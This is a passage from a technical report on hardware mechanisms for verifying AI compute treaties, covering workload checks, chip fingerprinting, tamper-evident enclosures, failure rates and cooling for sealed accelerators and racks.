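Petrie and Aarne prefer to check workloads using the compute graph, which might work across different chips better than counters or kernels. The number of operations can be calculated from the data block sizes that the developer's software declares. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* one nominally takes about 2*mkn* operations, whether the hardware uses transistors or light.

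Suitable formats for a common description already exist. Petrie and Aarne mention 11 possible starting points, including StableHLO and ONNX, which describe models in terms of standard operations. Accelerators need few kinds of operation. TPUs, for example, mainly support operations on blocks of numbers, basic arithmetic and a few functions such as exponentials. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building tools to translate accelerator kernels into a common description would take about four person-years.

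A developer could declare the whole graph in advance, which would let the guarantee processor check the plan before the work began. This suits a model that does the same operations every time, but not a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to different parts of the network depending on its content. For that kind of model, the developer would declare each operation as it happened. No general method can determine in advance everything that an arbitrary program will do, but a log of completed operations avoids this problem because it has no undecided branches.

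A common format would therefore solve the problem of describing the work, but not of checking the description. Petrie and Aarne think it would be easier to design than a programming language because it need not describe *how* a chip performs an operation. Leaving this out makes the format portable, but the order in which the chip adds numbers, how it rounds them and how much noise to expect are then missing too, and these all affect whether an honest result passes the check.

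Compilers also complicate checking, because they often fuse several operations into one to save time, and some intermediate results then never reach memory. For example, a widely used method of computing attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, never stores the full table of relations between them. The graph might declare that table as a step, but the guarantee processor would have nothing to compare it with. It could check only the result of the fused operation, which would take more computation. Different compilers fuse different operations, so which results can be checked depends on the chip and even on the software version.

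Petrie and Aarne plan to begin by measuring exactly when kernels run and when the contents of HBM change, across several types of accelerator. They warn that badly timed checks could create vulnerabilities, or slow developers down by ruling out ways of overlapping tasks. They also ask how easily an attacker could falsify the whole graph if the memory readings were false but the network traffic was genuine, which can't be determined from the format alone.

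A stricter version would let developers use the accelerator only through an approved framework, which could leave out forbidden operations. Petrie and Aarne would like such a framework to support several kinds of hardware. But the guarantee processor would still need a way to ensure that nothing reached the chip except through the framework, and someone would have to write and secure the framework's code for each chip. Petrie and colleagues expect that continually adapting verification methods to new technology could be slow and expensive, though they hope AI programming tools will reduce the cost. That hope looks more reasonable now that AI agents do much of the programming at leading companies, but a hostile government would still want its own experts to test the code for each chip.

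### The claim that survives

The ceiling based on peak rate gives the boundary more power than it might seem to have. Suppose the guarantee processors confine *N* accelerators to an isolated cluster, each with a peak rate of *R* operations a second. Over *T* seconds,

operations ≤ *N* × *R* × *T*.

A cluster of 1,000 accelerators, each running at 10^15 operations a second, could perform at most about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year. It would need at least about three years to reach 10^26, whatever it ran. If a model later moved to another cluster, the model's log would move with it.

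The verifier would need to measure *R* on randomly chosen chips, since the owner would benefit from understating it. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an operation, because many chips run faster with less precise numbers. Because the ceiling counts idle time, a developer who kept the chips 40% busy would use up the whole allowance after doing 40% of the permitted work. A loose ceiling could still be enough for owners who can prove that they run only small clusters, with little bandwidth to the outside, since Petrie and colleagues suggest that such owners might not have to verify their workloads in more detail.

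One board-level design can enforce some rules on different kinds of compute chip, but it cannot check every rule on every chip. If an accelerator exchanges digital data with the outside, every link passes through an interlock and the enclosure is secure, the design can control which devices exchange data, encrypt what leaves and require a licence to operate, whatever the substrate. With a measured peak rate for each type of chip, it can also set a ceiling on the total number of operations. To certify the actual number, the program that ran or the correctness of the results, it needs additional methods adapted to that type of chip and tested on it.

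## Tying a chip with no security of its own to the guarantee processor

All of this assumes that the guarantee processor and the compute die stay together. If the die has a key, cryptography can tie it to the processor. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI across CPUs and GPUs, describes how an Nvidia GPU and its CPU negotiate a shared key and encrypt their traffic with it. A guarantee processor could negotiate a key with the GPU in the same way, and a substitute GPU without the right credentials would fail the negotiation.

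A keyless die boots any firmware it receives and cannot sign a statement about itself. Anyone who connects the right voltages and data to its pins can use it. An owner could therefore divert it before anyone fits a guarantee processor, remove it from its enclosure later, or replace it with a different die. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that built-in security features take years to develop and that buyers have to ask for them while the architecture is still open. If the die already exists, something outside it has to tie it to the guarantee processor.

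Suppose a treaty register lists 10,000 accelerators by serial number. The verifier wants to confirm that the die in each enclosure is the registered one, and that the owner hasn't left a cheap decoy to answer the verifier while the real chip works elsewhere. It also wants any die removed from its enclosure to be useless outside it. A method can achieve one of these goals and fail completely at another. For example, a perfect fingerprint identifies a die but doesn't stop a stolen one from running.

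| Method | Identifies the die | Rules out a stand-in | Makes a removed die useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUF cover | Only if someone checked the die before closing it | Yes, while the cover is intact | No |
| Timing or power fingerprint | Yes, against an earlier record | Only if nobody can imitate it | No |
| Encrypted links and memory | No | Keeps strangers out of the cluster, but not a die swapped behind the interlock | Only for work that needs the cluster's data |
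| Withheld firmware | No | No | Until one copy leaks |
| Withheld calibration, unique to each chip | Partly, since another die would compute badly with it | Partly | Until the owner measures it |
| Factory record of each pairing | Only together with a fingerprint | No, but it can reveal missing chips | No |

### Covers and encrypted links

Nobody can reach a die under a PUF cover without losing the guarantee processor's signing key. This protection requires nothing from the die, so it works for any substrate. But because the die plays no part in signing, a valid signature doesn't show what is under the cover. The signature would be just as valid if the socket were empty, so identifying the die depends on whoever checked it before closing the cover.

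Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that retrofitted hardware may be easier to separate from the accelerator than hardware built into it, and they rely on the enclosure to prevent this separation. They also consider putting a chip-sized enclosure inside a larger one. An attacker would probably need something like a focused ion beam to get through the inner enclosure, and the outer one would keep such tools away. Even so, an attacker who gets in and accepts the loss of the key has a working die.

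Encryption at the interlock prevents a removed die from reading the cluster's traffic or the weights of any model that left the enclosure in encrypted form. This is valuable to a company that fears theft, but it matters less to a treaty partner, because the owner can supply other data, and a few thousand removed dies with ordinary network cards would make a working secret cluster.

A die with no keys can't decrypt anything, so the interlock has to send it unencrypted data. The encryption would still work if someone swapped the die behind the interlock. The wires between the interlock and the die, and any unencrypted memory the die uses, therefore have to be inside the enclosure.

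### Recognising a die by its timing

No two dies are exactly alike, and the differences affect their speed. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used this to track people's computers. Its program draws many points at once on the graphics processor, giving some of the processor's execution units extra work while the others finish immediately. Each draw takes as long as the slowest unit, so a series of draws produces a list of timings characteristic of that processor. The idea came from the arbiter PUF, a circuit that derives an identity from tiny differences in delay.

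Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, adapted the approach to AI chips. (Happel works at TamperSec, one of the companies that received flexHEG grants.) They worried that an owner with good laboratory equipment could extract the key from a GPU, move the GPU and leave a decoy to answer in its place. Their program makes threads in different parts of the GPU race to add one to a shared counter. The number each thread reads shows its place in the queue, and the order differs from chip to chip.

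An attacker could easily record and replay a single fixed fingerprint, so each test starts from a random number, the seed, which decides which threads take part and how long each one waits. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store the results. Later, the verifier would send the chip one of those seeds and compare its answer with the stored result.

The trial used 24 Nvidia H200s, two seeds and ten runs for each combination. The program identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from one run, and every time when it could use the better of two runs. This is encouraging because all the chips were the same model, but 24 is a small number. The 95% confidence interval for the perfect score extends down to 98.5%. At that accuracy, a data centre with 10,000 accelerators would have 150 mistakes in every round of checks.

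Enrolment would also take time. Each run lasts 2.9 seconds. If the verifier used one new seed a day for five years, the manufacturer would have to enrol about 1,800 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the trial, this would take nearly 12 hours per chip. With a new seed every hour, it would take about 12 days.

Tee and Happel leave open whether the fingerprint survives transport, temperature changes and years of use, and whether a faster machine could simulate the chip. Simulation has been a problem for arbiter PUFs, since software trained on a sample of their responses can often predict the rest. Checking response time gives only weak protection against a decoy that forwards the challenge to the real chip. If a 2.9-second run varied by 1%, the owner would have 29 milliseconds to spare, enough for a round trip through optical fibre to a chip 2,900 km away. An intact enclosure is a much better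 defence, because a decoy inside it could communicate only through the interlock.

A different kind of timing test is more useful for checking the type of chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program meant to let people who rent a GPU check what they are getting. The program measures how long each of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors takes to read from different regions of memory. On an H200, the multiprocessors fall into two groups of 66, and a read that crosses between the groups' halves of the cache takes 31 clock cycles longer. A V100, an older Nvidia GPU, has no such division. A verifier could use a test like this to support a ceiling on operations based on peak rate, because that ceiling depends on the die being of the declared type.

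The evidence that the method can identify a single die is weaker. The map of timings hardly changed while an RTX 5090 ran at full load for six hours, with a median variation of 0.09 cycles. The program also distinguished that chip from an RTX PRO 6000 without error, but those are different products with different numbers of multiprocessors. Since the map is the same each time, an owner who controlled the machine could record it once and send the recording instead of a new measurement. Alpay and Alpay don't claim that their method is tamper-proof against someone with physical control.

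A guarantee processor would improve on both methods by starting the test itself and timing it with its own clock. It could also measure power, since the current that leaks through idle transistors varies from die to die. Leakage rises with temperature and changes with age, so each comparison would need similar conditions and a recent record of the chip's leakage. Power may be the easier place to start for an analog or photonic chip, because every electronic die draws current and both programs run only on GPUs.

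### Withheld firmware and the single leak

None of these methods stops a removed die from working, but withholding its firmware is meant to. The guarantee processor keeps the firmware encrypted under the PUF key and loads it each time the die starts, so a die taken from an opened enclosure has no firmware to run.

Petrie and Aarne object that one leaked copy of the firmware would unlock every device. This problem is especially serious for a keyless die. Encrypting the firmware differently for each enclosure doesn't help, because all the copies are the same once decrypted. Issuing a new version doesn't help either, because the die has no rollback protection and will accept the old one.

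Take an owner with 10,000 sealed accelerators who has decided to leave a treaty, and suppose that an attack on an enclosure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recovering the firmware before the key disappears. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − 0.999^*k*,

which reaches 95% after about 3,000 attempts. The 3,000 failures cost the owner very little. Each one erased a key but left the die intact, so the recovered firmware revives those dies along with the 7,000 still in their enclosures.

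The owner may be able to get working firmware without attacking anything. If the accelerators are a country's own design, its government can ask the designer for the firmware, and a capable state could also write a replacement. Withholding firmware may deter smugglers and small companies, but it is a poor basis for a promise between governments.

### Calibration unique to each chip

The withheld data could instead be the accelerator's tuned coefficients. On an analog chip these might differ between dies, because each die has its own manufacturing errors. The attack on 10,000 enclosures would then yield about ten sets of coefficients, and each set would unlock only one chip.

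The weakness is that calibration is a measurement, which the owner can repeat. In a simple model, column *j* of an analog grid should give the result *x*ⱼ but actually gives

*y*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ,

where *a*ⱼ is an error in scale and *b*ⱼ a constant offset. Two inputs with known correct results, *x*ⱼ and *x*ⱼ′, are enough to find both:

*a*ⱼ = (*y*ⱼ′ − *y*ⱼ) / (*x*ⱼ′ − *x*ⱼ), and *b*ⱼ = *y*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ.

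Every column responds at once, so the same two inputs calibrate them all. If each device in the grid has its own error, the owner can measure the errors by applying a voltage to one row at a time. For a 512 × 512 grid, 512 tests measure all 262,144 devices. Repeating each test 10,000 times reduces random noise a hundredfold, and at a million tests a second this takes about five seconds.

Real chips would be harder to tune because some settings, such as the voltages that bias the converters, affect one another, and finding a good combination may take know-how that only the manufacturer has. But the same tuning procedure works for every chip of that design, so the objection about a single leak applies to the procedure too. Petrie and Aarne's wording allows for this, since they refer to an adversary who lacks a working "tuning procedure". Analog devices also drift, so they need recalibrating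 in service. If the guarantee processor does this, every enclosure contains a copy of the procedure.

An attacker could also get the coefficients from the manufacturer's records. If the factory keeps them in a database, an employee can copy them all at once. To avoid this, the guarantee processor could calibrate the die only after the enclosure is closed and keep the results inside.

Missing calibration may not disable the chip. Neural networks tolerate some error, and a network trained on an uncalibrated chip can learn to compensate for errors that stay the same. If each chip's calibration is unique, an attacker can't reuse the coefficients from one chip on another, but can still reuse the method for finding them. Unique calibration would probably delay a state by weeks or months of engineering work. A circuit that did nothing without a long secret number would be a real barrier, but a die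 with such a circuit would no longer be keyless.

Calibration can also help reveal a swapped die. The old coefficients would produce unusual errors on the new die, which the guarantee processor could detect when it recomputed samples. If the owner knew the coefficients, a digital stand-in could imitate the original die's errors, which is another reason to keep the coefficients inside the enclosure.

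### Designs that protect accelerators from outside

Security researchers have built several systems for accelerators that lack protection of their own. Like ccAI, most protect a customer's data, so they are better evidence of how much overhead outside protection adds than of whether it would keep a chip tied to the guarantee processor against a hostile owner.

An early example is *ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2022), which uses the FPGAs that Amazon rents out. It puts a "shield", which the developer can adapt, between the customer's circuit and the cloud company's logic on the same chip. The shield encrypts everything the circuit sends out, including to memory, and detects any alteration. A neural network layer that reads long blocks of data ran 20% to 35% slower, and a Bitcoin miner, which exchanges very little data, hardly slowed at all. Zhao and colleagues put the overall slowdown at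 0 to 122%, though their best result for one neural network accelerator, DNNWeaver, was 2.31 times the unprotected run time, or 131% more.

However, the manufacturer has to give each FPGA two keys, and the design assumes that the chip's package and supply chain can be trusted. Unlike an ordinary accelerator, an FPGA has configurable circuits, so it can also load a shield after manufacture.

The closest match to a flexHEG for chips without their own keys is the design in *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, by Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues at Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich. It puts a security controller in a container with accelerators that have no trusted execution environment. Sensors in the container detect pressure and vibration. The controller encrypts data that leave the container, decides which devices inside may communicate, and signs attestations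 on their behalf. In tests with storage, a database and image recognition, the design added an average overhead of 1.5% to 5%.

Their controller identifies an accelerator by its physical PCIe connection. When a new customer arrives, it cuts the power so that the accelerator restarts with its factory settings, then gives the accelerator a local identity. Because this method identifies the socket rather than the die, the controller would still attest to a different chip if someone had fitted one before closing the container. The restart restores the right firmware only if nobody has altered the stored copy.

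Dhar and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in the 2019 design that sealed accelerators and a controller in one chassis. Its builders removed the boot memory from each computer that managed the accelerators and wired the controller in its place, so the controller could monitor what the computer booted. A guarantee processor could likewise take the place of boot memory for a chip with no key of its own, supplying the firmware at every start. The chip would then have something close to secure boot for as long as it stayed in the enclosure.

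The controller's speed is more of a problem. Dhar and colleagues laid out the circuit for its data path in an older 28-nanometre process, where it occupies 0.46 square millimetres and handles about 13 gigabytes a second. They calculate that one could serve up to 2,236 accelerators, but that figure assumes an image model that needs only 5.4 megabytes a second per processor core. Matching the 900 gigabytes a second of an H100's NVLink would take about 70 such circuits, occupying about 32 square millimetres in total. That area is acceptable compared with the size of a large accelerator, but nobody built a version this large for these tests.

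The CPU can also provide protection. *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes CAGE, a design that uses the security features of new Arm processors to control which memory an accelerator can use. The slowdown was 0.58% to 5.31% on a GPU and 9.61% to 16.30% on an FPGA. CAGE assumes that the accelerator's hardware and firmware are trustworthy, which a treaty verifier can't assume.

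TeeM3, the design that isolates the tiles of a single chip, has the simplest protection against removal, because each tile is on the same silicon as the hardware unit that guards it. Every message carries the sender's position on the chip, which the sender can't forge, and one trusted tile with a key attests to all the others. Asmussen and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 5% on tasks that used accelerators and less than 1.5% for access to memory outside the chip. Access to another tile's on-chip memory was up to 20% slower, because that memory normally responds in a single cycle, so the check adds proportionally more time. The guarding unit uses 57% as much FPGA logic as a simple processor core and 18% as much as a larger one.

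| Design | Measured slowdown | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' shield | Almost none to 131% | The manufacturer's keys, the package and the supply chain |
| Dhar and colleagues' controller | 1.5% to 5% on average | Whatever chip was in the socket when the container closed |
| CAGE | 0.58% to 16.30% | The accelerator's hardware and firmware |
| TeeM3 | Under 5% on accelerator tasks | The chip as a physical object, unless it also encrypts memory |

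For a future analog or photonic accelerator, TeeM3 suggests that the maker could leave the computing part without a key and put a small digital unit with a key on the same die, or at least in the same package. This would be much easier than building security into the analog circuits, but it would still need the maker's help before production.

### One keyless chip from factory to data centre

Suppose an analog accelerator die, A-17, leaves the factory with no key. It was one of about 60 dies on its wafer. Some dies always fail, and only the factory knows exactly how many. If the factory makes 1,000 wafers and reports that 70% of the dies work when 75% do, 3,000 good dies are missing from the register. Fingerprinting can't reveal the missing dies, because nobody has recorded their fingerprints. Inspectors would have to watch the testing and see the rejects destroyed. Petrie and Aarne note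 that putting the guarantee processor on the main chip makes this sort of diversion harder, because the same mask prints both and so every die has a guarantee processor.

When A-17 is first tested, the tester records its serial number and fingerprint in a register. A dishonest tester could record a different die's fingerprint under that number and keep A-17, so the verifier might want to repeat a random sample of the tests.

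How easily A-17 can be stolen and used depends on where the guarantee processor goes. If it is a chiplet in A-17's package, a thief has to take the bare die and package it elsewhere, which for a large accelerator requires scarce equipment. If it is a card that someone adds when building the server, A-17 travels through warehouses and customs as a finished, unrestricted accelerator. This journey is probably when a retrofitted chip is most vulnerable. Guards, shipping records and a short route are the only protection, because a factory pairing can't help until both the chip and the card arrive. A missing chip shows up as a gap in the register at that stage, but it may already be in use.

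At the assembly site, the guarantee processor tests A-17 against its record, and then a technician closes the cover. Someone could swap the die between these steps. The guarantee processor is inside, so it can repeat the test after the cover is closed and create its signing key only if the result still matches.

A-17's devices drift in service, so its fingerprint gradually changes. A guarantee processor that requires a close match to the recorded fingerprint will eventually reject the real chip, but accepting a looser match makes the chip easier to imitate. The processor can update the record in small steps while the cover is intact and the power stays on. After an interruption, it should check the chip more strictly. TeeM3 provides a useful precedent with a counter that goes up whenever a tile restarts, which invalidates the tile's old connections. A guarantee processor could likewise require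 a new fingerprint test before A-17 rejoins its cluster.

Repair is a legitimate reason to open the cover. The replacement die needs its own register entry, and the verifier has to see the old die, A-17, destroyed or sealed up again, because a faulty analog chip may still compute well enough to be worth keeping.

If the owner leaves the treaty and cuts the cover open, the guarantee processor loses its key and the certificates stop, but A-17 still works and the owner can recalibrate it. Only a tamper response that physically breaks the die, such as a voltage surge, would prevent this. That response would not affect the 3,000 dies that left the factory unrecorded, because they never had a guarantee processor or an enclosure.

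## How much hardware to seal together, from one board to a wafer-scale system or a rack

A-17 had its own enclosure. Petrie and Aarne also allow for larger ones, around a tray, a rack or a whole data centre. In Nvidia's Blackwell version of the NVL72 rack, each board carries two GPUs and a CPU, each tray holds two boards, and 18 trays provide the 72 GPUs. A larger enclosure is easier to install, but something inside it breaks sooner, and more of the computing happens out of the interlock's reach.

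### What changes with size

Each row of the table includes whatever the rows above it leave unmonitored.

| Boundary | GPUs inside | Fitting it | Data that never reach an interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | New design for each package, with the maker's help | Traffic between the compute die and HBM |
| Board | 2 | New design for each board | Traffic between the two GPUs and their CPU |
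| Tray | 4 | Standard outer dimensions | Traffic between the two boards |
| Rack | 72 | Standard outer dimensions | All NVLink traffic |
| Pod of eight racks | 576 | Sheet metal around existing racks | Network traffic between the racks |
| Building | Tens of thousands | Walls and guards already exist | Everything except the site's outside connections |

Petrie and Aarne expect large enclosures to be quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. The NVL72 follows an open rack standard called MGX, so one cabinet design might serve several generations of GPU.

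A rack's wall is harder to defend, though. A rack 60 cm wide, 110 cm deep and 220 cm high has almost 9 square metres of surface, more than 500 times the area of the capacitive envelope that Garb and colleagues studied. At their 50 milliseconds a patch, one circuit would take about 26 seconds to check the whole surface, so a rack would need many circuits measuring at once. The wall area per GPU also doesn't shrink much as the enclosure grows. It is about 1,200 square centimetres for the rack and nearly the same for an eight-rack pod in MIRI's example design, which uses about 68 square metres of sheet metal.

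A single breach also yields more. Suppose an owner has ten teams that can each open one enclosure a week without setting off the tamper response. They would need about 19 years to get through 10,000 individually sealed accelerators, but only 14 weeks for the same accelerators in 139 racks. (A rack may take longer to open than a board, but probably not 72 times longer.)

The computing power of a single rack is growing quickly. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 has a peak of 3.6 × 10^18 four-bit operations a second, up from 1.44 × 10^18 for the previous generation, Blackwell. At full speed, one Vera Rubin rack would perform 10^26 operations in about 321 days, and a pod of eight would do so in 40. These figures overstate what a secret training run could achieve, because developers use four-bit arithmetic mostly for running models and no real workload keeps a rack at its peak. Still,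 the computing power inside one enclosure, once a negligible share of a treaty limit, may soon reach that limit.

Running a hidden model takes much less. MIRI notes that the memory in a modern rack can hold more than two copies of even the largest leading models. An undeclared model could therefore run entirely inside a sealed rack, with only its prompts and answers crossing the wall.

How much this matters depends on the rule. For a site that only serves customers, MIRI considers a pod the largest unit anyone would reasonably need to enclose. Even if each GPU produces thousands of tokens (pieces of words) a second, the customer traffic is only a few gigabits a second, which is cheap to monitor. Training needs far more traffic between pods, but a dishonest owner could train with much less traffic than an honest one would use.

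The largest enclosure is a whole building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running models, with strict internal partitions, data diodes, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, since the restrictions would rule out most ordinary uses. But the plan is meant to protect a trusted owner's model from foreign states, whereas in treaty verification the owner is the suspect and employs the guards.

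### How often something breaks

If *n* accelerators fail independently, each at a rate of *r* failures a year, the chance that all of them get through a year is

exp(−*nr*).

| Sealed together | *r* = 5% | *r* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accelerator | 95% | 90% |
| 4 (an NVL72 tray) | 82% | 67% |
| 8 (a common server) | 67% | 45% |
| 72 (an NVL72 rack) | 3% | 0.07% |

The 5% is only an illustration. For years the usual reference for GPU failures was Meta's training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. According to the breakdown that Lockwood reproduces, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions over 54 days and faulty GPU memory caused 72, or about 9% per GPU per year.

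*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures from Meta, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, the annual interruption rate from all causes is about 10% per GPU. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused just under a third of the interruptions, or about 3% per GPU per year. Meta had aggressively isolated faulty GPUs, and HBM has replaced the compute die as the main source of problems.

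The same paper puts a 100,000-GPU cluster at one failure every 18 minutes, or 29% per GPU per year. At the smaller job's per-GPU rate, such a cluster would have a failure every 50 minutes. Larger clusters have more network equipment and more chances for software to go wrong, which may explain part of the difference.

Other recent figures range from about 3% to 13% per GPU per year. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 GPUs that at its best ran 56.6 hours between failures, or about 5% a year. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records ten GPU errors in 55 days among 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in South Korea, or 13% a year. IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If those rates are per eight-GPU server, they come to 3% to 7.5% per GPU per year.

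| Source | Events counted | Per GPU per year | Chance that 72 GPUs have none in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training, for history | GPU and GPU memory faults | 9% | 0.1% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | GPU and GPU memory faults | 3% | 9% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | All interruptions | 10% | 0.05% |
| *The Ghost in the Datacenter* | Cluster failures | 5% | 2% |
| Lablup | GPU errors | 13% | Under 0.01% |

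Most of these events are interruptions, and many need no repair. For the ten errors in Lablup's cluster, the recommended fix was to restart the job, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Operators can do all of this without opening the enclosure if the guarantee processor allows remote resets. Replacements must therefore be rarer than interruptions, and 5% a year is a plausible replacement rate.

Failures tend to cluster in particular machines, which also helps. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator for planning how many spare machines a cluster needs, cites studies in which systematic failures are orders of magnitude more common than random ones. Suppose the average rack has 3.6 failures a year, as in the 5% example, but four-fifths of racks average one failure and the rest average 14. Then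 about 29% of racks would get through a year unopened, compared with 3% if every rack averaged 3.6. An owner could avoid many later openings by running the hardware for some weeks before sealing it and replacing the worst servers. The verifier would have to watch the accelerators during those weeks, because they would be unprotected.

The size of the boundary also affects *r*. In Salpekar and colleagues' data, solid-state drives caused 4.4% of the interruptions, network switches and cables caused 5.3%, and faults in PCIe devices, including some GPU faults, caused 18%. If the boundary encloses only the accelerators, technicians can replace drives and external cables without opening it.

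### What spares change

A sealed rack can keep working after some of its GPUs fail if the owner sets aside spares. Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors* reports that Nvidia recommends running an NVL72 with 64 GPUs and keeping eight as spares, which can do low-priority work until they are needed. If each GPU has a 5% chance of failing per year, the chance that the rack still has 64 working GPUs is as follows.

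| Time sealed | If each GPU fails alone | If one dead GPU disables its whole tray |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 34% |
| 2 years | 76% | 3.5% |
| 3 years | 31% | 0.2% |

Eight spares thus raise the rack's chance of lasting its first year from 3% to 99%, but only if the three healthy GPUs in a damaged tray remain usable. For the rack to have a 96% chance of lasting three years, the owner would have to plan on 57 working GPUs and treat 15 as spares.

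Training software matters just as much. Developers often split each layer of a model across a group of closely linked GPUs (tensor parallelism), and normally every GPU in the group has to work. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, calculate that with groups of 64, a cluster can lose nearly 10% of its training speed when 0.1% of its GPUs have failed. Their software lets a damaged group keep training with, for example, 62 GPUs and a smaller share of the data. In simulations, this cut the loss to 3%, or to less than 1% if the rack could supply extra power to the surviving GPUs.

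For a sealed rack, such software is close to essential. Arfeen and colleagues assume that an ordinary data centre replaces broken hardware in three to five days. At an annual failure rate of 5%, about 0.05% of GPUs would be out of service at any moment. If nobody opens the enclosures for two years, nearly 10% will have failed.

### Switched racks and grids

Spares are useful only if the network can route around the dead unit. In an NVL72, every NVLink switch connects to every GPU, so when a GPU dies, the others stay connected to each other. The NVL72 has 18 switch chips, and 64 GPUs need only 16, which leaves two spare. In Google's TPU grids, each chip passes on data for its neighbours, so a dead chip also breaks routes that other chips depend on. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne expect over-provisioning to be simpler for the switched design.

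In *InfinitePOD*, Shou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare how far one failure spreads. In an NVL72, it stays within the server. In the older TPUv3 grid, it can degrade the whole group of linked chips. In the TPUv4, which joins cubes of 64 chips through optical switches, it affects one cube. They then replayed 160 days of real faults from a cluster of about 3,000 GPUs, with jobs that needed groups of 32. The NVL72 wasted 9.67% of its GPUs and the TPUv4 design 10.30%, so the two look almost equally tolerant of faults.

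The waste has different causes, however. Shou and colleagues calculate the number of healthy GPUs left idle as

(*H* − *F*) mod *T*,

where *H* is the number of linked GPUs, *F* the number that have failed and *T* the size of the group a job needs. With *H* = 72 and *T* = 32, eight GPUs are idle before anything breaks. The first eight failures only use up this surplus, and the ninth is the expensive one, because it idles 31 healthy GPUs. A 64-chip cube holds exactly two groups of 32, so it wastes nothing at first, but the first failure breaks up one of the groups. In a rack that nobody can open, idle GPUs at the start are much better than a loss at the first failure.

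When a chip fails, according to *Morphlux* (2025), Google moves the job to another rack and sets the optical switches to link the new racks. This works when technicians can then repair the old rack. If racks were sealed against repair, the supply of fully working racks would keep falling. A grid therefore suits small enclosures that a technician can pull out and replace whole.

### Heat and power through the wall

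A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and current racks give off even more per GPU. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* cites an estimate of 120 to 140 kilowatts for the CS-4 and says this is about half the draw of comparable Nvidia and AMD racks. A rack of 72 GPUs would then draw around 250 kilowatts, or 3.5 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the processors, switches and power losses.

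Designers can put the barrier between the chip and its cold plate, the metal block through which coolant flows. The coolant then stays outside the enclosure, but all the heat has to pass through the barrier, which adds a temperature difference of

Δ*T* = *Pd* / (*kA*),

where *P* is the power, *d* the barrier's thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* the area of the chip. The B200 has about 16 square centimetres of silicon. A layer of ordinary plastic 0.3 mm thick, about as thick as Garb and colleagues' envelope, would add more than 1,000 °C, so a plastic mesh is out of the question. The same thickness of aluminium nitride, a ceramic that conducts heat well, would add only 1.3 °C, plus whatever the extra joint adds. The barrier would have to be something like metal tracks in a thin ceramic sheet, and its sensors would have to tolerate the chip's full swing in temperature.

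The alternative is to put the cold plate inside and let the coolant cross the wall. This doesn't limit the barrier's thickness, but it requires holes for the pipes. To carry away 250 kilowatts while warming by 10 °C, water has to flow at about 6 litres a second. At a speed of 2 metres a second, that requires an inlet pipe and an outlet pipe, each about 6 cm across. A single B200 would need pipes of about 4 mm, still far wider than the 0.3 mm hole that a good cover is meant to detect.

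Petrie and Aarne suggest covering such openings with a protective layer that lets liquid through. MIRI would lead cables, water and air through conduits with at least two right-angled bends, which would also make it harder to push a tool inside. Another of Petrie and Aarne's options is to keep a closed loop of coolant inside the enclosure and pass its heat through a metal wall to a second loop outside. No liquid then crosses the boundary, but the pump for the inner loop is sealed in and will eventually wear out. (Coolant can also carry hidden data, whichever way it crosses.)

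Power is easier to bring in, because a solid copper bar leaves no gap for a tool, but the current is high. At the 50 volts or so that many racks use internally, 250 kilowatts requires 5,000 amps. A three-phase supply at 277 volts needs only about 300 amps per phase, but then the power supplies have to be inside the enclosure, which adds to the parts that can fail there.

### Wafer-scale systems

Most chipmakers cut a silicon wafer into dozens of dies. Cerebras leaves it nearly whole and uses it as one processor, 21.5 cm on each side. Cerebras announced its latest system, the CS-4, in August 2026. The rack holds three wafers, each with its own removable unit, which Cerebras calls a backpack. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) puts the rack's power at 125 to 135 kilowatts, or up to 45 kilowatts per wafer.

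A wafer-scale system has no room for a chip-sized enclosure. Power enters through the front of the wafer, the cooling is on the back, and the data connections are along the top and bottom edges. The converters that supply the wafer's final voltage sit directly next to it, because delivering 45 kilowatts at under one volt takes more than 45,000 amps. No wall can go between the converters and the wafer, so the smallest practical enclosure is the backpack.

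It is a good one in several ways. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that each backpack has its own leak detector, energy meter and valves for disconnecting the water quickly. Cerebras has moved the pumps and heat exchangers out of the rack, so technicians could service them with the enclosure closed. Cerebras also plans to use the same rack platform for the CS-5, due in 2027, and the CS-6, so one enclosure design might last three generations.

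The wafer also has redundant cores and routes data around defective ones, as Jiahan Xie and colleagues describe in *Cerebras Systems and the Wafer-Scale Engine*. This lets the factory use wafers with flaws that would otherwise ruin them. The paper adds that Cerebras is still working on error recovery and on the difficulty of swapping wafers in the field.

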